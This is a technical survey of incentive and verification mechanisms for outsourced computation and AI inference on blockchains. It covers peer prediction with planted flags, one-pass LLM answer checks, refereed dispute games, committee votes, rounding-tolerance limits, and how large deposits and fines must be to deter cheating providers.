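Peer prediction pays people for honest reports that nobody can verify, by comparing each person's report with other people's. Simply rewarding agreement would fail in a network with little fraud, because validators could all earn the reward by approving without checking. Another problem is that payments under some standard rules grow without limit as fraud becomes rarer.

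Zhao and colleagues' solution, capture-the-flag peer prediction, adds flags to the work being checked, which are deliberate features that a validator can find only by checking. Because the protocol sets how often flags occur, honest reports vary even when there is no fraud. The protocol can calculate validators' payments without information about which results contain flags.

In their example, validators check the training of an AI model in stages. A quarter of the stages contain flag A, a quarter contain flag B, and the rest contain no flag. Each validator examines a random half of the stages, so it finds any given flag half of the time. For each stage, it reports "nothing", "flag A", "flag B" or "fraud". The table gives one validator's payment, where 1 is the cost of checking a stage.

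| This validator reports | Other reports nothing | Other reports flag A | Other reports flag B | Other reports fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| **Flag A** | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| **Flag B** | −1.54 | −4.46 | 6.47 | −1.24 |
| **Fraud** | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 |

For a validator that hasn't done any checks, the chance that an honest colleague will report a flag on a given stage is one in four. If the validator does its checks and finds nothing, the chance falls to one in six, because the checks have ruled out some flagged stages. Before costs, reporting "nothing" breaks even when the chance is about 23%, so a validator that makes this report gains on average if it has checked and loses if it hasn't.

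After costs, an honest validator earns 0.22 when it finds nothing and 0.47 when it finds a flag, for an average of 0.28 per stage. A lazy validator loses 0.22 by always reporting "nothing", 0.90 by always reporting the same flag and 0.20 by always reporting "fraud". These incentives hold as long as less than 4.5% of the work is fraudulent.

Zhao and colleagues use linear programming to make the largest payment as small as possible while ensuring that every honest report earns at least 0.2 after costs and every other strategy loses at least 0.2. They prove that suitable payments exist under mild conditions, including that honest work never looks fraudulent. With more than two validators, the protocol compares each report with all the others and pays the average.

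Honest checking is guaranteed to be a validator's best choice if all the others are honest. It is therefore a pure-strategy equilibrium, but the payment table also allows other equilibria. If both validators report "nothing" without checking, each earns 2.10 per stage, over seven times the honest average. If both always report "fraud", each earns 7.40. In either case, neither validator gains by switching alone. A protocol could detect that flags had disappeared from the reports, since honest validators report them on a quarter of the stages, but it would then need a rule for punishing the whole group.

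The scheme tolerates some malicious or colluding validators. The proven limit, as a share of the other validators, is the margin divided by twice the largest payment. In the example, that is 0.2/14.8, or one in 74, so the guarantee covers one such validator only if there are at least 75 in total. The actual tolerance may be higher, and a larger margin relative to the payments would raise the proven limit.

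The limit also assumes that colluders don't share what they find. If they do, one member can check and the others can save work by copying its report. Zhao and colleagues prove that comparing validators in pairs can't prevent this if the payments favour agreement. They consider such copying fairly harmless because at least one member still does the work, so the group acts like one validator with several votes. They rely on the blockchain's own protections, such as requiring a deposit, to deal with fake identities.

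### Checking a language model's answer in one pass

All these payments have to cover C for each validator, so a cheaper check reduces the total payment. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that checking a language model's answer is faster than generating it. A model has to finish each token before it can generate the next. A validator already has the whole answer, so it can run the model on the prompt and answer in a single parallel pass.

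Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% of the resources needed for inference, but their measurements suggest somewhat more. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and the validator's pass took 33, or 2.6% as long. Their formula for this ratio, the prompt's share of all the tokens, would give 80% for this test. Generation and checking require a similar amount of arithmetic, but checking is faster because it processes the tokens in parallel, which makes better use of the processor. A provider that already keeps its processors busy by serving many users at once would therefore save less by checking instead of generating.

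If each check takes 2.6% of the original computing time, three validators could check every answer for about 8% extra. Zhang and Wang's random recomputation adds less than 1%, and the same shortcut could reduce that further. VeriLLM's advantage is that it checks every answer, which matters if a single false answer could do a lot of damage.

To show that it did the pass, a validator has to reveal some of its hidden states, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer:

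1. Each validator runs the pass and publishes a hash that commits it to its hidden states.
2. Once all the hashes are in, a random draw that anyone can verify picks some positions.
3. The validator reveals its numbers at those positions and proves that they belong to its committed hidden states.
4. A smart contract compares them with the asserter's numbers, allowing for small rounding differences, and slashes validators whose numbers are too far off.

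Validators must commit to their own numbers before they receive the asserter's, which prevents simple copying. However, VeriLLM splits large models into segments that different groups of computers run, and a validator receives the previous segment's output as its input. A validator could therefore get the numbers it needs from a partner who checks the next segment.

The pass takes little compute, which also helps dishonest asserters. An asserter could generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once, which produces genuine hidden states for an answer the large model didn't generate. Comparing hidden states wouldn't reveal this, so VeriLLM also checks that the large model would have chosen the same tokens. If tokens are chosen randomly, this check requires a shared random seed.

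Comparisons that tolerate rounding differences sometimes give the wrong result. At the thresholds Wang and colleagues chose, 1.9% of honest computations failed and 0.15% of dishonest ones passed. Honest participants would have to earn enough to cover the occasional penalty.

In one example of Wang and colleagues' payment rules, validators who agree with the majority earn 6 and the others lose 2. They describe honest voting as the only Nash equilibrium, but their proof assumes that more than half of all validators are honest. The proof shows that an asserter will appeal against a rejection only if the asserter was honest, but not that validators who care only about money would choose to check.

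### When players can try to break the cryptography

Proofs for schemes like these usually assume perfect cryptography, in which a commitment reveals nothing until its owner opens it. Real commitments can be broken, though doing so is very hard. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou et al., 2025) shows that a Nash equilibrium of a game with perfect cryptography may not be an equilibrium of the same game with real cryptography.

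The simplest example is a guessing game. One player commits to a string of random bits, and the other wins by guessing all of them. With perfect cryptography, the second player can only guess at random. With a real commitment, it can also try possible openings one by one, which very slightly raises its chance of winning. Random guessing is no longer its best strategy, so the original equilibrium disappears. A looser definition of equilibrium that ignores gains below a fixed size doesn't help if the prize is large enough, because even a tiny increase in the chance of winning can be worth more than that.

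Psomas and colleagues propose the pseudo-Nash equilibrium instead. Roughly, a deviation counts as an improvement only if the player's average earnings over a feasible number of games would tend to be noticeably higher. Trying to break a good commitment doesn't count, because it is too unlikely to succeed to make a visible difference. They prove that a Nash equilibrium with perfect cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium with real cryptography, provided that the cryptography relies only on assumptions such as the difficulty of a mathematical problem. In ordinary games without cryptography, the two concepts are the same.

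The guessing attack matters little for validators in practice, because each attempt takes computing time and almost certainly fails. A more practical problem is that the result doesn't extend to cryptography that relies on people's behaviour. A blockchain is secure only if most of its participants, measured by computing power or deposits, are honest, and Psomas and colleagues cite research showing that participants can profit by manipulating it, for example by falsifying block timestamps. An analysis that assumes the blockchain is perfectly reliable can therefore miss profitable deviations.

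Lee's attention test draws its random numbers partly from the hash of a recent block, which somebody might manipulate. An asserter planning a fraud could try to avoid a test on its false claim this way. Lee argues that this doesn't weaken the protocol's security, because validators who stay attentive due to the tests on other claims would still catch the false one.

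## Deciding who is right when results differ

Planted errors, attention tests and random recomputation can all lead to a dispute, and someone must then decide who was right before anyone loses a deposit. Zhang and Wang assume this decision is always correct. In practice, the decision comes from a trusted party, a vote, or a procedure that narrows the dispute until almost anyone can settle it.

### Recomputation by a trusted party

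The simplest arbitrator runs f again and compares the results. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (Eisele, Eghtesad et al., 2020) describes a market where clients and asserters each list the mediators they trust, and every job uses a mediator that appears on both lists. If the client rejects a result, the mediator runs the job several times. If all the mediator's results match the asserter's, the client pays for wrongly rejecting the result. If the mediator's results differ from each other, the client pays for submitting a job without a fixed answer. Otherwise, the asserter pays.

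The mediator repeats the job because the client may be cheating. For example, a client could write a program that returns the right number but occasionally puts a minus sign in front of it. The client can read the answer either way, but when the minus sign appears, it rejects the result and hopes the mediator gets a plus. If the sign flips once in 100 runs and the mediator runs the job five times, there is a 95% chance that every run will show a plus and the mediator will blame an honest asserter. However, the client gets this chance on only one job in 100. Eisele and colleagues show that the platform can set its fines and the number of runs so that a rational client is honest with at least a certain probability.

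The mediator could also side with one party and split the other's deposit with it. The victim would then remove the mediator from its list, so a mediator can cheat each party only once. But a mediator with a thousand customers could cheat each of them once before closing down. Eisele and colleagues assume that mediators will value their reputation more than the gains from cheating, and leave the proof to future work.

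### Committee votes

A committee spreads this trust over many voters. In Zhang and Wang's protocol for AI inference, every node votes after a mismatch, but a voter must run the model to tell which of two hashes is right. One dispute in a network of 1,000 nodes would therefore cost 1,000C, nearly seven times the 150C that a dishonest server loses. If everyone is honest, no vote takes place, but the deposit deters cheating only if asserters believe that the voters would run the model.

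A smaller committee requires less computation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI service whose operators put down deposits on Ethereum. A result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. After a challenge, the protocol draws a committee in which larger deposits carry more weight. Each member reruns the request and votes on whether its output matches the asserter's byte for byte. The asserter keeps its deposit only if at least two-thirds agree with it.

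Under this rule, an asserter is slashed unless two-thirds of the votes clear it, so a group with just over a third of the votes can get an honest asserter slashed. Alves and colleagues therefore assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of the deposits. If colluders won a vote anyway, depositors could, as a last resort, agree on a separate version of the ledger that penalises the colluders.

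A small committee can also have a dishonest majority by chance. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) ends some disputes with a majority vote of a small committee. If a quarter of the candidates are dishonest, a random committee of three has a dishonest majority 16% of the time, and a committee of nine 5% of the time.

Even voters who take no bribes have to be paid to compute. Suppose running f costs 1 and a voter who sides with the majority receives 3. If the other voters compute and both parties are equally likely to be wrong, a voter earns 2 by computing and 1.5 on average by guessing. But if the asserter is at fault in 95% of disputes, a voter who always votes against the asserter earns 2.85 on average. The payment would then have to be more than 20 to make computing worthwhile.

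If all the other voters vote against the asserter without running the computation, no payment is large enough to make a voter run it, because voting with them earns the full amount and computing only adds a cost. The voters now face the verifier's dilemma instead of the validators. Peer prediction or a proof that the voter did the work could help too. EigenAI's voters run the request on trusted hardware, mainly to keep prompts private. If the hardware signed each vote, it could also prove that the voter ran the request.

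Payments can also bias the verdict. EigenAI's verifiers earn a share of the slashed deposit only if they convict. Yao and colleagues write that their committee gets a fixed payment whatever the outcome, but in their formulas members get a fee from the user after an acquittal and a share of the deposit after a conviction. If nine members split 30% of a 150C deposit, each gets 5C for a conviction, while the fee for an acquittal only has to exceed the cost of voting. Paying the same amount for either verdict would remove the bias. Eisele and colleagues already pay their mediators a fee that doesn't depend on whom they blame.

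### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An arbitrator can avoid redoing most of the computation by making the two parties find the exact point where they disagree. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how a weak client can get the right answer from several servers as long as one of them is honest. The client, or anyone else with little computing power, acts as the referee.

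Suppose a computation takes a million steps, and each step turns one state of the machine into the next. Both parties start from the same input but report different final states. The referee asks each for a hash of its state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the parties first disagree in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. The referee then repeats the question for the midpoint of that half. The table shows the first five rounds if the dishonest party's first wrong state comes after step 700,000.

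| Round | Step compared | Do the hashes match? | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | yes | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | no | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | yes | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | yes | 687,500 to 750,000 |
| 5 | 718,750 | no | 687,500 to 718,750 |

After ten rounds, about 1,000 steps are left, and after 20 rounds only one. The parties now agree on the state after step 699,999 and disagree on the state after step 700,000. The referee runs that single step and sees whose hash is right. A computation a million times longer would need only 20 more rounds.

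The dishonest party can't avoid being caught by mixing correct and false hashes. If it sends a correct hash, the dispute moves to a later part of the computation, and if it sends a false one, to an earlier part. It has to claim a step that turns a correct state into a false one somewhere between the correct input and the false output. The referee can check that step without seeing the whole state. If the hash is the root of a Merkle tree, the parties can reveal just the few entries that the step uses and prove that they belong to the state.

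Optimistic rollups settle disputes this way, with a smart contract as the referee. In *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, Ceresa and Sánchez (2025) wrote strategies for the honest party on either side of a dispute and used the proof checker Lean to verify that these strategies always win. The proof assumes that the honest party has enough money and can reach the blockchain in time. Ceresa and Sánchez knew of no dispute game being played on Arbitrum or Optimism. They regard the games as a deterrent that rational players never use, but that also leaves the games untested against a real attacker.

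Disputes over AI models are harder to referee because the models' states take up gigabytes and their steps run on graphics processors. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training. Hashing the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so the parties don't do it after every step. They save a limited number of states, find the first one on which they disagree, and rerun only the steps between that state and the previous saved one, hashing more often. With 100 hashes per round, a million training steps need three rounds instead of 20, and each party reruns about 1% of the training but stores a few terabytes. With 20 hashes per round, each party reruns under 6% and stores a few hundred gigabytes.

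Once the parties find the disputed training step, they compare hashes of each operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee runs only the first operation on which they differ, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Yao and colleagues use a similar search for inference. When each round split the work in two, disputes over four models took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger's share of the search took 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computation as running the model once.

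Refereed delegation needs at least one honest provider, but not an honest majority. Arun and colleagues point out that if every provider is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's wrong answer. If they all send the same wrong answer, there is no dispute.

### Refereeing rational asserters

Kong and colleagues' Minimal Refereed Mechanism relies on payments instead of an honest party. Each of its two asserters submits the root hash of a Merkle tree that covers the whole computation. Building this tree multiplies the work by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the memory used. If the two root hashes differ, the referee follows the trees down to the first block of data where they differ, checking at each level that the hashes are consistent. It then computes that block itself.

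An asserter who did the whole computation correctly always wins this arbitration. If both asserters cheated, either can win, but Kong and colleagues prove that honest computation is still the only equilibrium, even with the doubled reward for winning. In that equilibrium, the client only has to compare two submissions. They add that a client with many jobs could give most of them to a single asserter.

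Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because the referee looks only at the first disagreement. Suppose one asserter stops after 1,000 of a million steps and presents what it has as the final answer. The other can win by computing 1,001 steps and making up the rest. These strategies can't be an equilibrium, since the loser gets nothing and would have profited by doing the whole computation.

The equilibrium also isn't subgame perfect, meaning the honest strategy isn't the best response in every situation that could arise. If both asserters had agreed on a false block during arbitration, the referee would compute the next block from the false one, and an asserter who gave the true next value would lose. Kong and colleagues consider this harmless because rational asserters never reach that situation. They also assume that the asserters can communicate but can't make binding agreements, so a contract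 like the one Dong and colleagues imagine between two clouds could break the mechanism.

### When honest results differ

Every procedure so far assumes that honest parties get identical results. With AI models they often don't, because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and different types of processor split them differently.

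Arun and colleagues fix the order of operations in software, so that different processors return the same bits. This prevents some of the parallel work that makes the processors fast. Inference with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 218% longer on the older T4. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a larger A100, the slowdown was 98%. The software currently works only with 32-bit numbers and on one processor at a time.

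Alves and colleagues also require the asserter and everyone who checks its result to use the same type of processor and the same software versions. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, all the outputs were identical, and inference took only 1.8% longer. When they compared an A100 with an H100, none of the outputs matched. They compared hashes that included the model's internal scores for each token, so a difference of about one part in ten million was enough to cause a mismatch. During testing they also found that faulty memory changed results, so an honest asserter with a bad memory chip could lose its deposit.

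Requiring one type of processor shrinks the pool of validators, which can help colluders. If a fifth of a network's nodes are H100s, a party that owns half of those H100s has 10% of all nodes but half of the validators for jobs that require an H100. In Zhang and Wang's example, the required checking rate would then rise from 0.74% to 1.3%.

Yao and colleagues accept small differences instead. They ran each model on four types of processor, recorded how far the results of every operation differed, and tripled these differences to set the limits on what they accept. In tests with 1,000 inputs, no honest result led to a dispute. They also tried to change a model's output by adding errors small enough to stay within the limits, and never succeeded. The settings their system requires slowed inference by 0.3%.

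| Method | Processors allowed | Measured slowdown of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of operations (Arun and colleagues) | different types, 32-bit numbers | 58% to 218% for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Fixed hardware and software (Alves and colleagues) | one type per request | 1.8% |
| Tolerance limits (Yao and colleagues) | different types | 0.3% |

The models and number formats differ, so the slowdowns are only roughly comparable. Tolerance limits also make the committee necessary again. A mathematical bound on the rounding error can settle a dispute without a vote, but it is far looser than the measured limits. On an 8-billion-parameter model, up to 2.4% of attacks stayed within the bound and changed the next token. If a result falls within the bound but outside the measured limits, the committee has to vote.

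### How many wrong rulings the incentives can bear

The following calculation adds errors to Zhang and Wang's condition and is not theirs. Let a be the probability that a check ends with the punishment of an honest asserter, and b the probability that a wrong result passes a check. These cover everything that can go wrong, from rounding differences to a biased vote. An honest asserter then earns R − C − pa(R + S) on average, and one that does no work earns R − p(1 − b)(R + S). Without collusion, honest work pays more if

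p(1 − a − b)(R + S) > C,

and the participation condition is

R − C ≥ pa(R + S).

Punishing honest asserters weakens the incentive condition as much as acquitting dishonest ones does, because the first error makes honesty less attractive and the second makes cheating more attractive. However, only punishing honest asserters drives them away.

With a reward of 1.2C, a deposit of 150C and a checking rate of 0.8%, p(R + S) is 1.21C. The sum a + b must then stay below about 17%, and a must stay below about 16.5%. If the asserter also controls 10% of the validators, the limit on a + b falls to about 8%.

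| Checking rate | Limit on a + b for honest work to pay more | Limit on a for honest asserters to take part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 5.5% | 19% |
| 0.8% | 17% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 34% | 13% |
| 5% | 87% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.13% |

Checking more often compensates for missed fraud, but it also exposes honest asserters to more wrong rulings. A protocol that raises its checking rate therefore needs a more accurate arbitrator, a smaller deposit or a higher reward.

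The last row matters even when checks are rare, because it describes validators, whose results are always compared. With the same reward and deposit, an honest validator loses money if it is slashed in more than about one in 750 checks. Nodes would then want to be asserters but not validators. If every node had to serve in both roles, then at a checking rate of 0.8%, the asserter could be wrongly punished in about 8% of checks and the validator in another 8% before honest nodes lost money.

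The measured error rates are low enough for asserters but may be too high for validators. Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,000 tests, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With a deposit of 150C, VeriLLM's false alarm rate of 1.9% would cost an honest validator 2.9C per check on average, more than twice its reward.

Errors need not be expensive if the deposit and checking rate are no higher than necessary. The incentive condition requires p(R + S) to be more than C/(1 − a − b), so wrong rulings cost an honest asserter at least

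aC/(1 − a − b)

per job. If a is 1% and b is zero, that is about 0.01C. But suppose a network compares outputs byte for byte while half of its nodes use A100s and half use H100s. About half of all checks on honest results would then fail. A committee with the same mix would never reach a two-thirds majority for the asserter, so a would be about 50%. The expected loss would be at least C per job, and no combination of deposits and checks would produce honest work for a reward below 2C.

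Yao and colleagues also include error rates in their incentive condition, but their formula counts false alarms against an honest asserter on all jobs, even unchecked ones. If 5% of jobs are checked, checks miss 0.1% of frauds and the false alarm rate is 1%, their formula requires a fine of 25 times the saving from cheating. The fine falls to about 20 times the saving if false alarms are counted only on checked jobs. At a false alarm rate of 5%, no fine is large enough under their formula, but a fine of 21 times the saving is enough if false alarms are counted only on checked jobs.

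## How large the deposit must be

Most deposits in the examples so far are multiples of C, the cost of computing one result. Zhang and Wang's deposit of 150C is enough to stop an asserter from skipping one cheap AI inference. The same deposit can be too small if a false result is worth much more than the work it saves, if the asserter has many tasks open at once, or if a fine takes only part of the deposit. A larger deposit helps in each case, but locking up money also has a cost.

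### Frauds worth more than the work

Let G be everything an asserter can gain from an unchecked fraud, including any bribe. If nobody colludes, Zhang and Wang's Theorem 1 simplifies to

R_A − C + pS > (1 − p)G.

For a valuable fraud, the honest profit R_A − C is too small to matter, so the deposit has to satisfy

S > G(1 − p)/p.

At Zhang and Wang's checking rate of 0.735%, (1 − p)/p is about 135, so an asserter would have to lock up about $135 million to deter a fraud worth $1 million. Zhang and Wang don't calculate such cases. The table extends the calculation to other checking rates. Its last column covers frauds that pay off even if a check exposes them, where the deposit must exceed G/p.

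| Checking rate | Deposit per $1 million of gain, if a check stops the fraud | Deposit, if the asserter keeps the gain anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.735% | $135 million | $136 million |
| 10% | $9 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $2 million |
| 100% | 0 | $1 million |

The last column applies when somebody acts on a result before the check is finished. Alves and colleagues recommend EigenAI for such uses, including bots that trade or liquidate assets and programs that settle prediction markets or insurance claims. They give the same condition, (1 − p)G < pS, which depends on how G compares with S. They argue that cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability" because verification costs little compared with what a fraud could earn, but a low verification cost only makes it affordable to check more often. They leave deposits and audit rates to a later governance process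 and give no numbers.

*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) makes the same kind of comparison for whole blockchains. It defines a blockchain as safe if the least an attacker must lose is more than the most it can gain. In June 2023, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets, and its validators had deposited $33 billion. In the paper's model, an attack costs a third of the deposits, or $11 billion. The paper argues that Ethereum may still be safe, because an attacker can profit only from transactions that trigger an action elsewhere, such as an exchange paying out money. Similarly, G is only what a cheat could gain by changing an AI model's answer, not the value of everything that depends on that answer.

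Deb and colleagues study offences that leave signed evidence, such as voting for two conflicting versions of the ledger, so an attacker is sure to lose its deposit. Random checks, by contrast, miss most frauds, so the deposit has to be many times the gain. Deb and colleagues also propose using slashed deposits to compensate victims, but with random checks most victims would never find out about the fraud.

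A check that examines only part of a computation requires an even larger penalty. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that cover a random sample of a language model's layers. In its example with a 70-billion-parameter model, a check has a 3 in 161 chance of catching a single false part. The penalty must then be more than 53.7 times the gain if every task is checked, and more than 537 times if one in ten is. But an asserter who falsifies only one part saves little work, so the gain may also be small.

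Validators also need larger deposits if they can help a valuable fraud succeed. Sheng, Rana and colleagues recommend that each rollup validator's minimum deposit include the value of the transactions it checks.

### Many open tasks, one deposit

Zhang and Wang's condition covers one task at a time. Suppose an asserter with a deposit of 150C accepts 1,000 tasks before the protocol settles any of them, and saves 1,000C by making up all the answers. At a checking rate of 0.735%, the protocol checks about seven answers and finds them all false. Seven fines of 150C would cost more than the asserter saved, but it has only one deposit to lose. After losing 150C and about 9C in rewards, it is still about 841C better off than if it had been honest.

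If nobody colludes, cheating on every task becomes profitable with as few as 31 open tasks. A protocol can prevent this by limiting the number of open tasks or by requiring a larger deposit for more of them. An asserter who cheats on all N open tasks gets caught with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the deposit has to satisfy

S > N(C − pR)/(1 − (1 − p)^N).

The next table uses this formula, which is not in Zhang and Wang's paper, with their reward and checking rate.

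| Open tasks | Deposit needed | Deposit per open task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135C | 135C |
| 10 | 139C | 13.9C |
| 100 | 190C | 1.9C |
| 1,000 | 992C | 0.99C |
| 10,000 | 9,912C | 0.99C |

A single deposit can cover a thousand open tasks. An asserter who cheats on all of them is almost certain to be caught, so the deposit only has to match the total savings from cheating. The asserter must also be unable to withdraw the deposit while tasks are open, so Wang and colleagues make departing nodes wait for a fixed period before they get their money back.

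*OPFL* (2026) uses one deposit for many rounds of federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without revealing their data. In its example, a participant skips 100 of 1,000 training rounds. If the work saved is worth 1 unit, the required deposit is 1.11 units when the protocol checks 10% of rounds and 1.76 units when it checks 1%. Checking a tenth as often raises the deposit by only 59% because each of the 100 skipped rounds is another chance to catch the participant.

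The smaller checking rate is safe only if the protocol expels a participant after the first failed check. A cheating participant would then skip about 100 rounds on average before being caught, saving 1 unit and losing 1.76. If it could skip all 1,000 rounds before any verdict, it would save 10 units and still lose only 1.76.

The same problem arises in restaking, where money that already secures Ethereum also serves as a deposit for other services, including AI inference. In the model in *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025), attacking several services at once costs the attacker at most their total deposit. A deposit large enough to deter fraud against any one service may therefore be too small to deter fraud against all of them at once.

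### Unpaid earnings as the deposit

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a deposit that grows with the number of open tasks. The client gets each answer immediately, but the network withholds the payment for, say, seven days. If a check exposes fraud during that time, the asserter loses all its unpaid earnings. An asserter that does 2,000 jobs a day has about 14,000 payments at stake without locking up any money of its own.

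Busier asserters have more unpaid earnings to lose, so the network can check a smaller share of their work. Lin and Zhang calculate that about 0.32 checks per asserter per day are enough, however many jobs it does. This figure assumes that checks catch 90% of the frauds they examine, and it includes a safety factor of two. The network therefore checks 0.16% of an asserter's results at 200 jobs a day and 0.016% at 2,000. A new asserter has no unpaid earnings yet, so the network always checks its first job and requires a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. Checks become less frequent as the earnings build up. A new asserter with 2,000 jobs a day undergoes about 21 checks before its unpaid earnings reach their full level.

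Lin and Zhang's proof assumes that an asserter can't cheat again once a check has caught it, but the verdict may take days. The following calculation, which is not theirs, assumes 2,000 jobs a day. An asserter that always cheats produces about 7,000 false answers on average before a check catches one, and another 2,000 for each day the verdict takes. If cheating saves nearly the whole payment for each job, as Lin and Zhang cautiously assume, cheating is profitable when verdicts take longer than 3.5 days, because the savings then exceed the 14,000 payments the asserter loses. If cheating saves only half of each payment, it is unprofitable even when verdicts take the full week.

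An honest asserter with larger unpaid earnings also loses more when a check wrongly finds fraud. Lin and Zhang show that a longer waiting period or a busier network can't solve this, because both increase the loss to honest and dishonest asserters equally. The false-alarm rate must instead be low relative to the rate at which checks detect fraud. If honest asserters will accept losing at most 1% of their income and checks catch 90% of frauds, no more than 0.9% of checks on honest work can end in a false alarm. Wang and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 1.9% would be too high.

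Losing unpaid earnings doesn't deter valuable frauds, because a week's pay for cheap inference may be only a few dollars. Lin and Zhang count only the saved computation as the gain from cheating, so they leave out anything a cheater gains from the false result itself.

### When a fine takes only part of the deposit

Zhang and Wang's protocol takes the whole deposit at once. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study protocols that take only a share α of whatever is left. An asserter in their model saves an amount Δ in every round in which it runs a cheaper model, and a check always catches it. The usual one-round condition is

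pαS₀ ≥ Δ,

where S₀ is the deposit at the start. It makes the average fine in the first round at least as large as the saving.

In later rounds this may no longer be true. Suppose the protocol checks 1% of rounds and each fine takes 20% of the deposit. The one-round condition then requires a deposit of 500Δ. The first fine takes 100Δ and leaves 400Δ, so the average fine falls to 0.8Δ per round, less than the Δ the asserter saves. After ten fines, the deposit is down to 54Δ and the average fine to about 0.1Δ. The fines can never total more than the original deposit, but the savings continue for as long as the asserter keeps operating.

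How much this matters depends on how long the asserter expects to stay. Shang and colleagues represent this by a discount factor δ, which is roughly the chance that the asserter is still there in the next round. Their corrected condition can be written as

S₀ ≥ Δ/(pα) + δΔ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the one-round deposit, and the second is the present value of all the savings after the first round. With δ = 0.95, an asserter expects to stay for about 20 rounds, and the second term is 19Δ. This raises the required deposit from 500Δ to 519Δ, a multiplier of 1.038, as in the paper's example. The required deposit is 599Δ for an asserter who expects to stay for 100 rounds and about 1,500Δ for one who expects to stay for 1,000.

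Excluding asserters whose deposit has fallen below a minimum hardly helps. If the minimum is a tenth of the original deposit and each fine takes 20% of what remains, an asserter is excluded only after its eleventh fine. At a checking rate of 1%, it can cheat for about 1,100 rounds before that happens.

If the protocol takes the whole deposit at the first offence, the asserter has no deposit left to keep cheating with and also loses its future rewards. At a checking rate of 1% and δ = 0.95, an asserter who always cheats earns 16% less under this rule than an honest one, even if the deposit only just meets the one-round condition. Shang and colleagues note that protocols avoid full confiscation because checks of AI inference sometimes fail honest work.

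A simpler remedy, which Shang and colleagues don't consider, would be for the protocol to take 20% and require the asserter to restore the full deposit before accepting more work. Every round would then start with the same deposit, and the one-round condition would be enough. Delaying payment would also give a cheating asserter more to lose. Shang and colleagues rule out delayed payment because waiting for a check would slow the service down, but Lin and Zhang's network delays the payment without delaying the answer.

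### Are existing systems at risk?

Shang and colleagues estimate that three inference systems pass the one-round test but still allow profitable cheating. At δ = 0.95, the estimated gain over honest earnings is 5.4% to 8.2% for EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% for VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% for Sertn AVS.

These estimates don't fit the paper's assumptions. The formula behind them applies to a deposit that only just meets the one-round condition. For a system like EigenAI, where the saving is a quarter of the reward, the corrected condition requires a deposit of about 130 times the reward. Shang and colleagues put actual deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward, so by their own condition cheating would lose money.

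The percentages also seem too high for a deposit that only just meets the condition. With the values given for Sertn AVS, the formula puts the gain at 0.14% to 0.24%, about a tenth of the stated range. For a system like EigenAI, it puts the gain at about 0.9%.

The discount factor, however, may be too low. Shang and colleagues estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave per day, which implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995 rather than the 0.92 to 0.98 they use. The correction then rises from about 4% to somewhere between 13% and 40%, but the required deposit is still at most about 175 rewards.

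The model doesn't describe two of the systems accurately either. Alves and colleagues don't specify EigenAI's audit rate or what share of the deposit a fine takes. In VeriLLM, a committee checks every task, and the fines in Wang and colleagues' example are fixed rather than proportional to the deposit.

Having many queries per round may be a more serious risk. Shang and colleagues define a round as one day but measure the deposit in rewards per query. Suppose an asserter answers 10,000 queries a day, saves a quarter of the reward on each by cheating, and has a deposit of 10,000 rewards. If the protocol treats a day's frauds as one offence and takes 20% of the deposit, the asserter saves 2,500 rewards and loses 2,000, so it profits on the first day, while the deposit is still whole. This is the same problem as with many open tasks, and the corrected condition solves it only if Δ covers the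 whole day's savings.

### Fines and checks that depend on past behaviour

Shang and colleagues propose a mechanism with three parts:

- The protocol gives each asserter a suspicion score based on unusual outputs, changes in response times and disagreement with other providers. A higher score leads to more frequent checks.
- A fine takes a larger share of the deposit if the asserter's record suggests that it cheats. In their example, the share rises from about 20% to 50% after a proven fraud.
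- An asserter who leaves gets its deposit back gradually over 200 rounds, and the protocol can still fine the part that remains locked.

The first part works only if cheating produces a measurable signal. Shang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They replaced some of the answers with those of cheaper models, either compressed versions of the same model or smaller ones, and measured the signal. In all nine combinations, the signal rose with the share of substituted answers, fastest at low shares. It was generally stronger when the two models differed more in cost.

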